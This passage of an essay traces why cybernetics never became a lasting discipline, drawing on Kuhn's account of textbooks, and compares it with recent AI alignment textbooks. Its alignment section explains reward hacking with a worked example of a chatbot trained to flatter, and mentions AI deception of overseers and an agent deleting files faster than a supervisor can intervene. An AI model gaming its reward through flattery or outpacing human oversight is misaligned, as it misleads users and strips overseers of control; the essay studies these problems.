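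The narrower claim about careers does not depend on any of this, and the places where cybernetics lasted support it well. A Soviet student could take a degree with "cybernetics" in its title, then a higher degree, and then a post at an institute with the word in its name. Reading had undergraduates, accreditation and employers for its graduates, and it kept its degree for about thirty years after Brunel's department merged into electrical engineering. Brunel gave George and Pask chairs and attracted students, but those students had few departments to apply to when they finished, and in 1979 Scott, for example, was training to be a schoolteacher.

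Because careers in cybernetics were improvised, the field also depended on friendships. Wiener broke with McCulloch and Pitts in 1951, and Malapi-Nelson, relying on recent biographical work, attributes the break to a false story that Wiener's wife told him about their young colleagues and his daughter. Wiener sent a telegram ending all connection with their projects. Pitts, who had regarded him as a father, burned his doctoral research and began to drink heavily. After a quarrel this bad in physics, students can move to another physics department, but these three men had been the center of American cybernetics, and nobody had the job of replacing them.

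### The idea of a machine

Malapi-Nelson does not think any of these outside causes is sufficient, and he looks for a cause within the theory. In his view, cybernetics was an inquiry into what a machine is, and two of its best thinkers undermined cybernetics by pursuing that inquiry to its conclusion.

Ashby defined machines by their behavior, so a lung recovering from pneumonia counted as one. This definition extended the idea of a machine to learning and adaptation, which proved hard to mechanize, and it made a machine's material irrelevant. Von Neumann, meanwhile, had concluded that McCulloch and Pitts's networks were inadequate as an account of the human mind. In 1946 he wrote to Wiener about this and proposed that they turn to something more basic, the way a virus reproduces. His later work on self-reproducing machines moved from a physical model to an abstract theory of automata. Cyberneticians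 had thought of machines as physical versions of theories. Once a machine could be an abstract pattern, they had less reason to build one, and less distinguished them from mathematicians and programmers.

Ashby's own work gives the argument some support. After the homeostat he tried to build a larger adaptive machine, the dispersive and multistable system, and Pickering agrees that this project foundered in the 1950s. Much of the later research on thinking machines did also take the form of programs.

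But Soviet cyberneticians had read the same theorists, and the move from physical to abstract machines did them no harm. Glushkov published a book on the design of digital automata in 1962, the year his institute took the name of cybernetics, and the institute routinely worked on abstract automata. Malapi-Nelson could answer that Glushkov's work was computer science and that cybernetics in the original sense had died out in Kyiv too. That answer would save the argument only by making it a claim about which ideas deserve the name, and the argument would no longer explain why one country had posts for cyberneticians and another did not. Conceptual problems also seldom close departments. Psychology, for example, has kept its departments even though psychologists have never agreed on what a mind is.

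### Absorption

Ronald Kline's 2015 book *The Cybernetics Moment* traces how cybernetics lost its standing as a universal science in the United States while its language, especially talk of information, became ordinary. On this view, the field lost its separate identity more than it failed. Malapi-Nelson says that information theory, computer science, genetics, AI and artificial life have cybernetic roots, though he admits that historians have not finished tracing the connections. He also thinks that the next generation of AI researchers made a point of denying those roots.

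Donald Sholl, a neurologist in the Ratio Club, called his membership "one of the most important factors" in the development of his work. Neuroscientists now measure how much information a nerve cell transmits without thinking of themselves as cyberneticians. The case for absorption of cybernetics is weaker in control engineering, because its methods existed before Wiener wrote about them.

The absorption of cybernetics into other fields describes where its ideas went better than it explains why it had so few departments. Statistics is used throughout the sciences, which has given statisticians more work, and economists still have posts of their own after exporting their methods to law and political science. Other fields could do without cyberneticians because cybernetics had little more to offer once they had its main ideas. In the Soviet Union, most of the work done under the name came to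 be computing and applied mathematics, so the subject changed there too, but the institutions and the label stayed. Western cybernetics had few institutions of its own in which the same could happen.

### A core without a discipline

In *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik* (2005), a review of the literature on the emergence and "disappearance" of cybernetics, Schramm concluded that the field had a programmatic core, and so a kind of paradigm, but could not establish itself as a discipline. Until the 1970s it had looked likely to become the leading science of the information age. Schramm thinks the usual models of how disciplines develop do not satisfactorily explain this course, and that researchers need new ones, partly because universities short of money now limit or cancel specialties.

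Cybernetics had a core in the sense of a program. It set out to study control and communication wherever they occur, and Scott's fifty conference-goers could use that program. But it had no syllabus that teachers in different universities would have accepted. Schramm's finding and the complaint about missing fundamentals can therefore both be true, since a program can attract people to a field without giving them a syllabus for training their successors.

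The claim about models is a fair criticism of the common assumption that good new ideas will produce a discipline. It is less fair to Ben-David and Collins, who expected ideas to lead nowhere unless people could make a new occupation out of them. Their account fits Illinois and Brunel quite well. It fits the Soviet Union less well, because the state there created the occupation first and the people who filled it brought their own subjects with them.

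Reading's experience bears out Schramm's worry about budgets. Its cybernetics degree had students and accreditation and led to jobs, but the university closed it anyway, along with its degrees in electronic engineering and artificial intelligence. The closures did little harm to those two subjects because many other British universities taught them, so lecturers who lost their posts could apply elsewhere, while a cybernetics lecturer would have had to apply for posts in another subject.

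## What a textbook shows about a field's maturity

Cybernetics was not an established science at most Western universities in 1956, though someone who came across Ashby's book that year might well have concluded that it was. The book had definitions, theorems, graded exercises and an answer section, which readers seldom find outside subjects that universities already teach. Inferring a field's maturity from its textbook relies on an idea that many people associate with Thomas Kuhn, although his own claims were narrower.

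### What Kuhn claimed

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argues that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of achievements that its members all recognize and from which they learn their problems and standards. Textbooks come afterward. They present "an already articulated body of problems, data, and theory" and have to be rewritten after each scientific revolution. In a passage that the blogger koganbot, in *Kuhn 9*, identifies as Kuhn's first use of the word "paradigm", Kuhn wrote that textbooks contain "concrete problem solutions that the profession has come to accept as paradigms".

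Kuhn wrote that a growing reliance on textbooks, or on something equivalent, had invariably accompanied a field's first paradigm. Even if he was right, a field could have a textbook without having a paradigm. He was also describing a whole community's reliance on textbooks, which one author cannot create just by writing one.

He thought natural science students unusual in reading little except textbooks until they begin their own research, in the third or fourth year of graduate work. Students of history, philosophy or social science also read original works, so they keep meeting rival solutions that they have to judge for themselves. By this comparison, the Illinois students' *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, with its reprinted articles, resembles a reader for a philosophy course more than a physics textbook.

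Kuhn also did not claim that a paradigm gives a field lasting institutions. He said in his preface that he had written almost nothing about social and economic conditions outside science. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, he observed that specialist journals, specialist societies and a place in the curriculum have usually come with a field's first paradigm. But he limited this to a period that began in the early nineteenth century and ended recently, when these arrangements "acquired a prestige of their own". Once people know what an established science looks like, they can set up a society or a journal in the hope that their field will become one. The American Society for Cybernetics, for example, was founded before its members had an agreed subject to practice.

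### Learning from solved problems

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn admitted that he had used "paradigm" loosely, in at least 22 ways by one sympathetic reader's count. Kuhn now separated two main senses. One was everything that a scientific community shares, including its formulas, favorite models and values. The other, which he thought deeper, was the exemplar, a solved problem that students learn to imitate.

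Science students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then could not do the problems at the end. Kuhn concluded that people learn a law largely by working the problems. Newton's second law, f = ma, relates a force to the mass and acceleration of the body it acts on. For a falling stone it becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s is the distance the stone has fallen. For a weight swinging on a string of length l, it becomes

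mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. A student cannot get the second equation just by staring at f = ma. She has to see the weight as a falling body that the string holds to an arc, so that only part of gravity, mg sin θ, speeds it up or slows it down.

Researchers learn from one another's solutions in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and came to see a pendulum's swing as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then solved the motion of a solid pendulum by imagining it as many tiny pendulums joined together and asking how high they would rise if they came apart. Daniel Bernoulli found how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by treating it as many particles, each rising as high as its speed allowed. All three problems use one law, which people at the time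 stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent", a phrase that means little to someone who has not worked the problems.

Ashby's exercises can teach in this way too. A reader who has done the one about the general and his signalers can learn to see a hospital ward as a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes. But two such readers may draw different tables. For a ward of 30 patients, one might record whether each patient has a fever, which gives 30 bits of variety. The other might record only whether anybody needs a doctor tonight, which gives 1 bit. Both have followed Ashby, who insisted that variety depends on the observer. Ashby's readers mostly worked alone, whereas physicists train on the same problems and have teachers who correct their mistakes, so two physicists would write equivalent equations for the pendulum. Kuhn called this shared way of seeing "time-tested and group-licensed".

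A few people did extend Ashby's solutions as Bernoulli extended Huygens's, notably in the work on stability that Robert May took into ecology. Cybernetics could still have what Schramm calls a kind of paradigm, since Kuhn had come to think that even the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms in the broad sense. Kuhn wrote in 1969 that a field matures when it gets the kind of paradigm that supplies challenging puzzles and clues to their solution, and assures a clever researcher of success. Ashby's book had very few puzzles for researchers, though it had plenty for beginners.

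### Guarantee, likelihood and consensus

People who take a textbook as a sign of maturity may have any of these claims in mind:

- A textbook guarantees that a field will become a lasting discipline.
- A textbook makes a lasting discipline more likely.
- A textbook shows that people in the field agree on its basic problems and methods.

A textbook does not guarantee that a field will get its own university departments. Cybernetics had Ashby's textbook, yet most Western universities did not create a department for it. The Soviet Union did have cybernetics faculties, but a guarantee would have to hold in every country.

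The claim about consensus is the closest to Kuhn's, and cybernetics is a good test of it. The introductions by Tsien, Ashby, Beer and Pask had little in common except feedback. Kuhn describes a similar situation in optics before Newton, where no writer could take a common body of belief for granted, so each felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations and addressed rival schools as much as nature. If a textbook is any teaching book with exercises and answers, then Ashby's shows that one can exist without consensus.

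If a real textbook is defined as one a community relies on, the claim that a textbook shows a field is mature becomes true almost by definition, and nobody can use it without first finding out whether the community exists. Kuhn noticed the same circularity in his own argument, since he had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares and a scientific community as people who share a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first. For a large community, he suggested looking at members' highest degrees, the societies they join and the journals they read. For a group of a hundred or so, he suggested looking at who attends the same conferences, exchanges drafts and cites whom.

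The Macy guests would probably pass Kuhn's test for a small group. But he also expected members of a community to have had similar educations and read the same technical literature, which the anthropologists, mathematicians and physiologists at Macy had not. Kuhn allowed that a subject can go a long time without its own community. He thought that until about 1920 many groups of specialists used theories of matter as tools, and different groups chose different theories. Feedback was in much the same position in the 1950s.

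### How much should a textbook change a forecast?

The remaining claim, that a textbook makes a lasting discipline more likely, could mean that textbooks help fields last, or only that fields with textbooks last more often. A textbook can help. Kuhn thought it saves researchers from justifying every concept, so they can start where the book leaves off and write short articles for colleagues. *"Textbook Science" before and after Structure* (Wray, 2024) describes Kuhn's view that textbook science is a misleading reconstruction of how scientists reached their results, but also drives their everyday research. Wray adds that Ludwik Fleck, whose 1935 book anticipated many of Kuhn's ideas, explains how textbooks stabilize groups of scientists.

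This help depends on colleagues having read the same book. Patton, in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, argues that Kuhn was mainly trying to explain scientific practice, and that education and initiation into a research tradition are a key part of his account. On that reading, a textbook is one part of a training that also includes teachers, laboratories and examinations, and Ashby's readers had only the textbook.

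The claim that fields with textbooks last more often needs numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose that 30 percent of young fields last. Suppose also that early textbooks appear in 60 percent of the fields that last and in 40 percent of those that do not, while a field's own degrees appear in 50 percent and 10 percent. For 100 young fields, the counts are:

| | Fields that last (30) | Fields that do not (70) | Share that last |
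|---|---|---|---|
| Early textbook | 18 | 28 | 18 of 46, or 39% |
| No early textbook | 12 | 42 | 12 of 54, or 22% |
| Own degrees | 15 | 7 | 15 of 22, or 68% |
| No degrees of its own | 15 | 63 | 15 of 78, or 19% |

Seeing a textbook should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate from 30 percent to about 39, and seeing a degree should raise it to about 68. In this example, more of the lasting fields have textbooks than degrees, but textbooks are the weaker sign because they are also common among the fields that failed. Degrees are probably the stronger sign in reality too, because a degree needs a university committee, several teachers, and students willing to spend years on it, while a textbook needs only one determined author and a publisher.

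A young field with a textbook but no degree may even be less likely to last than young fields overall. Suppose that every field with its own degree also has a textbook, since its teachers need one to assign. Then 15 of the 18 lasting fields with textbooks also have degrees, as do 7 of the 28 failed fields with textbooks. That leaves 24 fields with only a textbook, of which 3 last, or 12.5 percent, compared with 30 percent of all young fields. If textbooks and degrees are instead unrelated among lasting fields and among failed ones, the figure is about 26 percent.

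Judging cybernetics by its lack of a degree would have been harsh in 1956, because the field was only eight years old and few fields have degrees so early. The absence of a degree is informative only after a field has had enough time to establish one. A late textbook isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since AI's first appeared after 15 years and AI still became a discipline.

Figures on how often fields with textbooks survive would be hard to collect. A historian who started from a present-day university catalog would find textbooks in nearly every field, and might conclude that textbooks all but guarantee survival, because the catalog leaves out the fields that failed. Kuhn's method has a similar weakness. He typically chose a subject that scientists study today, such as optics, and traced it back to its first paradigm. Wang, in *A Research on Kuhn's Theory of Science Textbooks*, reports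 that critics have concentrated on how widely the theory applies, and failed fields are an obvious place to check this.

### Objections to the counterexample

Ashby's book was one man's proposal and recorded nobody's consensus, so its fate has no bearing on Kuhn's theory. That distinction is less helpful to anyone trying to judge a young field, because the book looked like a textbook. One man's proposal could still have succeeded. Kuhn says that before textbooks became common in the early nineteenth century, books such as Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's work on chemistry defined the problems of their fields. Each drew lasting followers away from competing ways of working and left them plenty of problems to solve. Ashby's book was perhaps a candidate for this older role, although it had the form of a textbook. It failed to draw such followers because readers could adopt it without leaving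 their own fields.

The failure of cybernetics is enough to refute the claim that a textbook guarantees a field will last, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that a textbook makes lasting more likely. The invented figures in the table show how weak. A forecaster might think it equally likely that textbooks have the predictive value in the table and that they have none, in which case 30 percent of fields last with or without one. On the first view, 61 percent of fields with textbooks fail, and on the second, 70 percent. When she learns that one such field failed, her confidence that textbooks have predictive value should drop from 50 percent to about 47. It would take 16 failures in a row to bring it below 10. Even the drop to 47 is too large if she heard about cybernetics because it failed, since anyone who looks for a failed field with a textbook will probably find one whichever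 view is true.

A third objection is that cybernetics succeeded by being useful to everyone. Kuhn's history gives this some support, because scientific communities can merge and divide without having failed. Physics became a single community only in the mid-nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and natural philosophy came together. Textbooks also make it hard to see when one field has absorbed another's ideas, because they cover earlier work only where it contributes to present problems. Chemistry books, for example, credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element, although he offered it to argue that no such thing exists. Other sciences may therefore owe more to cybernetics than their textbooks suggest.

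Anyone who defends cybernetics by saying that other fields absorbed its ideas has to name the ideas that survived. Information theory and neural networks have lasting places in university courses, but most of their teachers and students did not learn them from Ashby's textbook. His law of requisite variety never became a standard part of a control engineer's training. If absorption counts as success, Ashby's textbook was little help in predicting it.

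The best objection is that a field can have mature ideas without lasting departments, or the reverse. Kuhn developed the idea of a paradigm after a year among social scientists, whose disagreements about legitimate problems and methods surprised him, yet their subjects had departments. Eighteenth-century electricians, by contrast, agreed on their foundations by about 1780, decades before specialist journals and societies became normal. Reading closed its cybernetics degree because of figures that did not depend on whether the theory was sound.

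The objection is correct, and it limits what the case of cybernetics can show. Even a textbook that records a consensus is evidence only about a field's ideas. Predicting whether the field will have departments in 30 years also requires looking at its students, posts and budgets. Judging ideas and institutions separately does not make cybernetics look much better, because at most Western universities it lacked both shared research problems and posts.

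### What to ask of an early textbook

One way to judge a young field by its textbook is to check whether its researchers share the problems in the exercises. Few of Ashby's exercises were problems that several cyberneticians had been working on. The field would have looked more mature if different groups had published solutions to the same problems and criticized one another's answers. An urgent problem is not a good substitute for a shared one. Ashby's example of unemployment was urgent, but no student could have begun on it. Kuhn thought natural scientists progressed quickly partly because they could choose problems they expected to be able to solve, while engineers and doctors often had to take whatever needed solving.

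Another sign of a field's maturity is that the author's rivals would use the same textbook. Two schools that disagree about what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution will, as Kuhn puts it, "talk through each other", and a textbook from one will be of little use to the other. Rivals who disagree only about interpretation can still assign the same exercises. Chemists of the early nineteenth century argued fiercely over whether atoms existed, but they all used Dalton's rules about the proportions in which elements combine. After Franklin, electricians argued for years over whether electricity was one fluid or two, decided that no experiment could tell, and carried on with the same research.

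Sales and translations are weak evidence of who requires a textbook, since a person can buy it out of curiosity and a state publisher can translate it because the subject is in favor. It means more if students must pass an examination on the book before they can take the next course, and more still if a university with no connection to the author adopts it. Ashby's record is poor by that standard, since the known courses that used his book are few and scattered.

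The last thing to find out is what a textbook's readers do after reading it, which takes years. The test that Ben-David and Collins applied to founders' students works for a book's readers too. Some will start research where the book leaves off and write articles that assume its contents, while others will find it useful and go back to their own work. Kuhn thought that a maturing science moves from books that any interested person can follow to short papers that only specialists can read. In 1961, five years after Ashby's introduction was published, cyberneticians were still writing introductions for each new audience.

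## AI alignment textbooks compared with the cybernetics case

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, accidents and rivalry between the companies and countries building AI. Until recently, AI safety courses relied on a "patchwork" of links to blog posts and papers, according to a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose among charitable projects. Since 2024 at least four textbooks have appeared for four kinds of reader, much as Tsien, Ashby, Beer and Pask wrote four introductions to cybernetics between 1954 and 1961. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two sets of books, so this one is an inference from what they contain and who uses them.

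### Four textbooks

The broadest textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It is for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates and assumes no background in AI or philosophy. Its eight chapters cover catastrophic risks, how AI systems work, the safety of single systems, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, collective action and governance. The book's website has quizzes and discussion questions. The "Alignment" section takes up 19 of about 490 pages, while the chapter on collective action, much of it game theory, takes up 84. Smith (2025), in a message from the center titled *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, reported more than 500 students in the center's online course.

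The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris publishes a free online textbook of more than 600 pages. It grew out of courses at the École normale supérieure (ENS) and in a master's program called MVA, which CeSIA described as the first accredited AI safety courses in France. Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, write for policymakers, researchers, engineers and concerned citizens. Their first four chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. The other five are more technical:

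- evaluations, or how to test what a system can do and tends to do
- specification, or how to tell a system what people want
- generalization, or why a system may learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that do things they cannot easily check
- interpretability, or how to find out what is happening inside a system

Teachers can also use the book's discussion guides.

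Travis LaCroix, a philosopher now at Durham University, could not find a suitable textbook for a course he taught in Canada. In Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025), he says existing materials were too advanced or scattered among journal articles. His book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025), is written for undergraduates from the humanities and the sciences and uses many case studies. One of its twelve chapters covers AI safety, and an appendix covers the control of superintelligent machines.

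The fourth book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), is for people who train AI models. Nathan Lambert led such work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In seventeen short chapters, he teaches engineers, scientists and students methods for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. Several chapters end with suggested experiments, and Lambert provides code and recorded lectures.

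Some teachers still prefer not to use a textbook. The University of Massachusetts graduate course AI Alignment has no textbook and does not adhere to any particular definition of alignment, according to its web page, *CS 690S*.

### What the books share

The contents lists and chapter summaries show how far the four books overlap. "Not listed" means that a topic has no heading or summary of its own, though it may still appear in the book.

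| Topic | Hendrycks | Grey and colleagues | LaCroix | Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that pursue a flawed measure of the goal | Section | Chapter | Chapter | Chapter |
| Testing systems | Section | Chapter | Chapter | Chapter |
| Understanding what happens inside systems | Section | Chapter | Section | Section |
| Deception by AI systems | Section | Section | Not listed | Not listed |
| Keeping control of very capable systems | Section | Chapter | Appendix | Not listed |
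| Government and regulation | Chapter | Chapter | Section | Not listed |
| Training on human preferences | Not listed | Section | Not listed | Most of the book |
| Bias and fairness | Section | Not listed | Section | Not listed |
| Game theory | Chapter | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All four books cover the first three topics, but they do not always mean the same thing by testing. Grey and colleagues want to know whether a system is dangerous, while LaCroix asks whether a benchmark can measure alignment with human values at all. The first topic is a better candidate for a shared core because all four books describe nearly the same problem.

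Suppose a company trains a chatbot by asking people to compare pairs of answers, and three times in four they prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The usual method first turns such comparisons into a score for each answer, called a reward. In the standard formula, the odds that people prefer one answer to another are e raised to the difference between their rewards. Odds of 3 to 1 therefore give a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Training then looks for the behavior π that maximizes

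E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward, π₀ is the model's behavior before this stage, and KL measures how far the model has moved from it. The number β sets the penalty for moving. As Lambert shows, the best behavior gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β).

If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, a β of 1 makes it flatter people 75 percent of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. At a β of 0.5 it flatters them 90 percent of the time, and at 0.1 about 99.998 percent. The raters preferred frankness a quarter of the time, but a model trained with a penalty this weak almost never offers it. Nobody at the company wanted this result, but ratings were the closest measure they had of good answers.

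Hendrycks calls this problem proxy gaming, Grey and colleagues call it reward hacking, Lambert calls it over-optimization, and LaCroix treats it as a misspecified objective. Ashby's critics complained that he gave old concepts new names. Alignment researchers have a similar habit, but a student could learn these four names in one lesson. After doing the calculation on paper, a reader of Lambert can also train a small model, lower β and check whether the model behaves as the formula predicts, which Ashby's readers could not do.

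### One field or several

The cybernetics case suggests asking whether researchers share the problems in an AI alignment textbook's exercises, whether rivals would use the same book, whether students must pass an exam on it, and what its readers do afterward.

Alignment does best on shared problems. In 2016 Dario Amodei and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named five: unwanted side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits this list with turning philosophers' concerns into a technical research program. LaCroix, who does not share many of those concerns, still devotes a section to the list. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a special track on alignment at its main conference in 2025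 and again in its 2026 proceedings, so researchers who have never met referee one another's work. Cyberneticians had nothing quite like this list. They could all cite the law of requisite variety, but few of them had a next step to compete over.

Governments have also begun to publish lists of shared problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes priorities for evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, specifying their purpose and verifying that they work as specified. These overlap with the first two rows of the table.

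Rival research communities, however, write their own textbooks. LaCroix rejects the usual definition of alignment, on which AI systems should pursue goals that match human values. He borrows a model from economics in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Problems arise because the objective is poorly stated, because the principal lacks information about the agent, or because several principals want different things. On this view, privacy, bias and environmental damage are all alignment problems. Hendrycks leaves privacy and environmental damage to other authors to concentrate on new risks that could be catastrophic. Dignum, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2026), who come from research on responsible AI, offer students a "shared vocabulary" in *Trustworthy AI* that distinguishes trustworthy AI, responsible AI, ethics and governance.

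The philosopher of science Rune Nyrup teaches ethics to computer science students and is among the readers LaCroix hoped to reach. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, recommends the book warmly but would be reluctant to assign later chapters without the one that sets out LaCroix's own definition. He also thinks LaCroix stretches the definition too far. If a child dies mining minerals for microchips, the injustice is partly that nobody delegated anything to her or on her behalf. Nyrup suggests keeping the name "value alignment problem" for the first of LaCroix's three kinds, the poorly stated objective. All four textbooks agree on that topic, and Nyrup chose it without comparing them.

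The alignment textbooks look weakest on examinations. In *AI Safety Atlas*, an early 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, Grey and colleagues estimated how many students used their book. ML4Good, a series of short training camps, had about 250 a year, university courses at ENS and Saclay about 100, an online program called AI Safety Collab about 80, and a course in Vancouver between 30 and 50. Only the students at ENS and Saclay, about a fifth of the total, were clearly using the book in a university course, and its authors had created or taught some of those courses. The Vancouver course seems to have belonged to a campus AI safety group. Hendrycks's 500 students took a course run by his own center. Some other universities may use these books without reporting it, but, as with Ashby's textbook, few teachers unconnected with the author are known to have examined students on them.

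Readers of AI alignment textbooks seem to go on to research faster than Ashby's readers did. Participants in Hendrycks's course spend their last four weeks on projects, and the course website lists the best under *Featured Projects*. The 2025 winners included a method for detecting attacks on groups of AI agents, a way to judge how far to trust benchmarks, and a study of China's prospects for centralizing its computing power. These are real research topics, but a computer security specialist would be the best judge of the first and a China analyst of the third.

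Researchers have also used Hendrycks's book as a reference work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether what AI systems read about AI affects how they behave. It uses questions in which a system must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. A language model wrote 1,503 of these questions from the textbook and 2,671 from 136 other documents, including 53 posts from the blog of the AI company Anthropic and 24 podcast transcripts. That other researchers treated the book as a fair summary of the field's worries suggests it has some standing there, though most of the questions came from the other documents.

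There is a good case that the textbooks record real convergence, at least on the problem of flawed measures. Lambert came to it from engineering and LaCroix from philosophy, and neither had much reason to copy Hendrycks. Hendrycks also agrees with Grey and colleagues on deception and loss of control, but this is weaker evidence because their organizations belong to the same movement. Grey and colleagues call the two books complementary, and their sources include the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, websites where that movement developed many of its ideas. On those topics, the textbooks may present one group's view before others have examined it. The group could still be right, but the books cannot show that.

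The alignment textbooks are also unusually easy to change. The second edition of Ashby's textbook came out eight years after the first with the same text. Lambert logged changes to his own textbook in most months between August 2024 and April 2026. *AI Safety & Security*, a 2026 online book, has a part for results from the past twelve months, which move into the main chapters as they mature. Grey and colleagues listed the risk that their text would go out of date faster than they could revise it by hand. Kuhn expected a field to rewrite its textbooks after a revolution. Monthly revision may mean that the field's core ideas are still changing, or only that online books are easy to update.

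### The two fields side by side

The next table compares the fields on the parts that a discipline needs, and adds the neighbors that could take over the work.

| Part | Cybernetics in Britain and the United States | AI alignment in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed core | The early introductions shared little except feedback | Several shared technical problems, but no agreed definition of alignment |
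| Degrees | A few, mainly at Brunel and Reading | Courses within other degrees, as at ENS and Massachusetts |
| Chairs | A few, at Brunel and Reading | Posts in other subjects, such as computer science and philosophy |
| Journals | One main American journal, which its society lost in the early 1970s | A track at a large AI conference; much work also appears as preprints and blog posts |
| Funders | At the BCL, the Air Force gave 15 of 25 grants | Foundations, the European Commission, governments and AI companies |
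| Employers | A few laboratories and university departments | AI companies, non-profits and government institutes |
| Fields able to absorb the work | Control engineering, AI and operations research | Machine learning and security engineering |

Alignment looks most like cybernetics in having few degrees and chairs of its own. The professors who praise Hendrycks's book on its opening pages hold posts in computer science or engineering, just as Wiener remained a professor of mathematics. A student who wants a doctorate in alignment generally has to enroll in another subject and find an interested supervisor.

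Funding is broader than it was for the BCL, which relied heavily on the military, but individual projects can still be fragile. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, and a smaller grant through Manifund helped pay for the *AI Safety Atlas*. When Grey and colleagues appealed for money in 2025, they had one full-time worker and asked for at least €47,000 to continue for six months, and up to €183,000 for a year with translations and paid teachers. In his CV, Segerie (2026) describes the ML4Good training camps as funded by the European Commission. The books by LaCroix and Lambert depend less on such grants because commercial publishers sell them.

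### Employers and absorption

The most important difference is that large employers want alignment researchers. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, companies increasingly do the work of making AI models safe. Non-profits do some of it too, and they have more resources than universities and can move faster. Governments, including Singapore's, have set up AI safety institutes. No company in 1956 sold a product that would fail without a cybernetician, but a company that sells a chatbot today needs people who can stop the chatbot from flattering customers or helping criminals. Lambert's book teaches some of the skills they use.

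There is even a small labor market for people who explain the subject. Grey and colleagues justified the salary they were asking for by comparing it with advertised posts at six other organizations, including one for a specialist at BlueDot, a British training provider, at £60,000 to £90,000. People also move between employers. One of the book's scientific advisers had worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit, before joining Anthropic. Ben-David and Collins asked whether newcomers could expect to make an occupation of a new science, and by that test alignment is already well ahead of where cybernetics was after its first textbook. Turner's test for a discipline is stricter. It requires departments to hire people with doctorates in their own field, while AI companies hire from machine learning, physics, mathematics and elsewhere.

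These employers make it less likely that the work will simply stop, as it did at the BCL, but they probably make it more likely that other fields will absorb it. A company needs people who can train and test models, whether or not their degrees mention alignment. Lambert's subtitle, "LLM alignment and post-training", pairs alignment with a stage in building large language models (LLMs), and a student could learn both in a machine learning department. *Mind the Gap!* describes a related field, AI security, that adapts safety concerns to present-day systems, and *AI Safety & Security* already treats safety and security together.

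A field can be absorbed into others and still keep its identity, as control engineering did. Control engineers mostly worked in other engineering departments, yet they kept their own textbooks and societies, and employers knew what they could do. Alignment could last in the same way inside computer science, and it would lose little by having no department. Cybernetics fared worse, because other fields took the parts they could use and no group remained responsible for the whole.

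Whether the harsher version would be a loss depends on the part of alignment in question. Training on human preferences would probably do well under any name, since companies have commercial reasons to improve it. Wiener's mathematics of prediction similarly remained in use for a long time without the rest of his program. Work on whether very capable systems might deceive their overseers is less secure. Companies have some reason to support it, because deception makes a product worse, but the benefits may be distant and the findings may delay a release. Hendrycks's chapters on collective action and governance have no obvious place in machine learning.

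The more serious loss would be independent judgment. Whoever decides whether a company's system is safe enough should not depend on that company for a salary. *Mind the Gap!* repeats a criticism that researchers often substitute benchmarks for ethical criteria, a practice critics call "safetywashing". Universities could supply independent judges, but Transformer points out that companies now build the most advanced models in private, where universities can't see them. The BCL's referees were outsiders who judged only the part of each proposal they knew. Alignment has many more qualified referees, but if most of them work for the companies whose systems need judging, the field will be short of independent ones.

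A defender of absorption could answer that independence did not save cybernetics. After 1987 the American Society for Cybernetics focused on its own members' interests and shrank to about a hundred people. That is a fair warning against separating from the people who build the machines, but it does not show that alignment researchers should work only for them. Government institutes and universities can employ researchers who study companies' models but do not sell them, provided the companies give the researchers access.

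### Ashby's law in 2026

Some ideas from cybernetics have already reached AI alignment. Hendrycks lists negative feedback among eight principles of safe design, and Lambert's first example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a thermostat. The law of requisite variety appears in at least three 2026 papers on AI systems.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), whose title adapts that of Wiener's popular book, calls cybernetics the missing science of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It states Ashby's law of requisite variety as a theorem and adds that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralize every disturbance. That is too strong as a general rule, because something other than the regulator may absorb some of the disturbances, as the shell does in Ashby's tortoise example.

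*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) improves on the bare law by separating what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. Only effective variety counts for control. A heater may be too weak to warm a room in a blizzard, or it may respond too slowly, which the paper calls a lack of temporal variety. This accounts for delay, which Ashby's simple tables of drafts and heater settings left out. Suppose a supervisor can either stop an AI agent or let it continue, but needs a minute to decide, and the agent can delete a company's files in a second. The supervisor cannot stop the deletion in time, so he has only one of his two responses against it.

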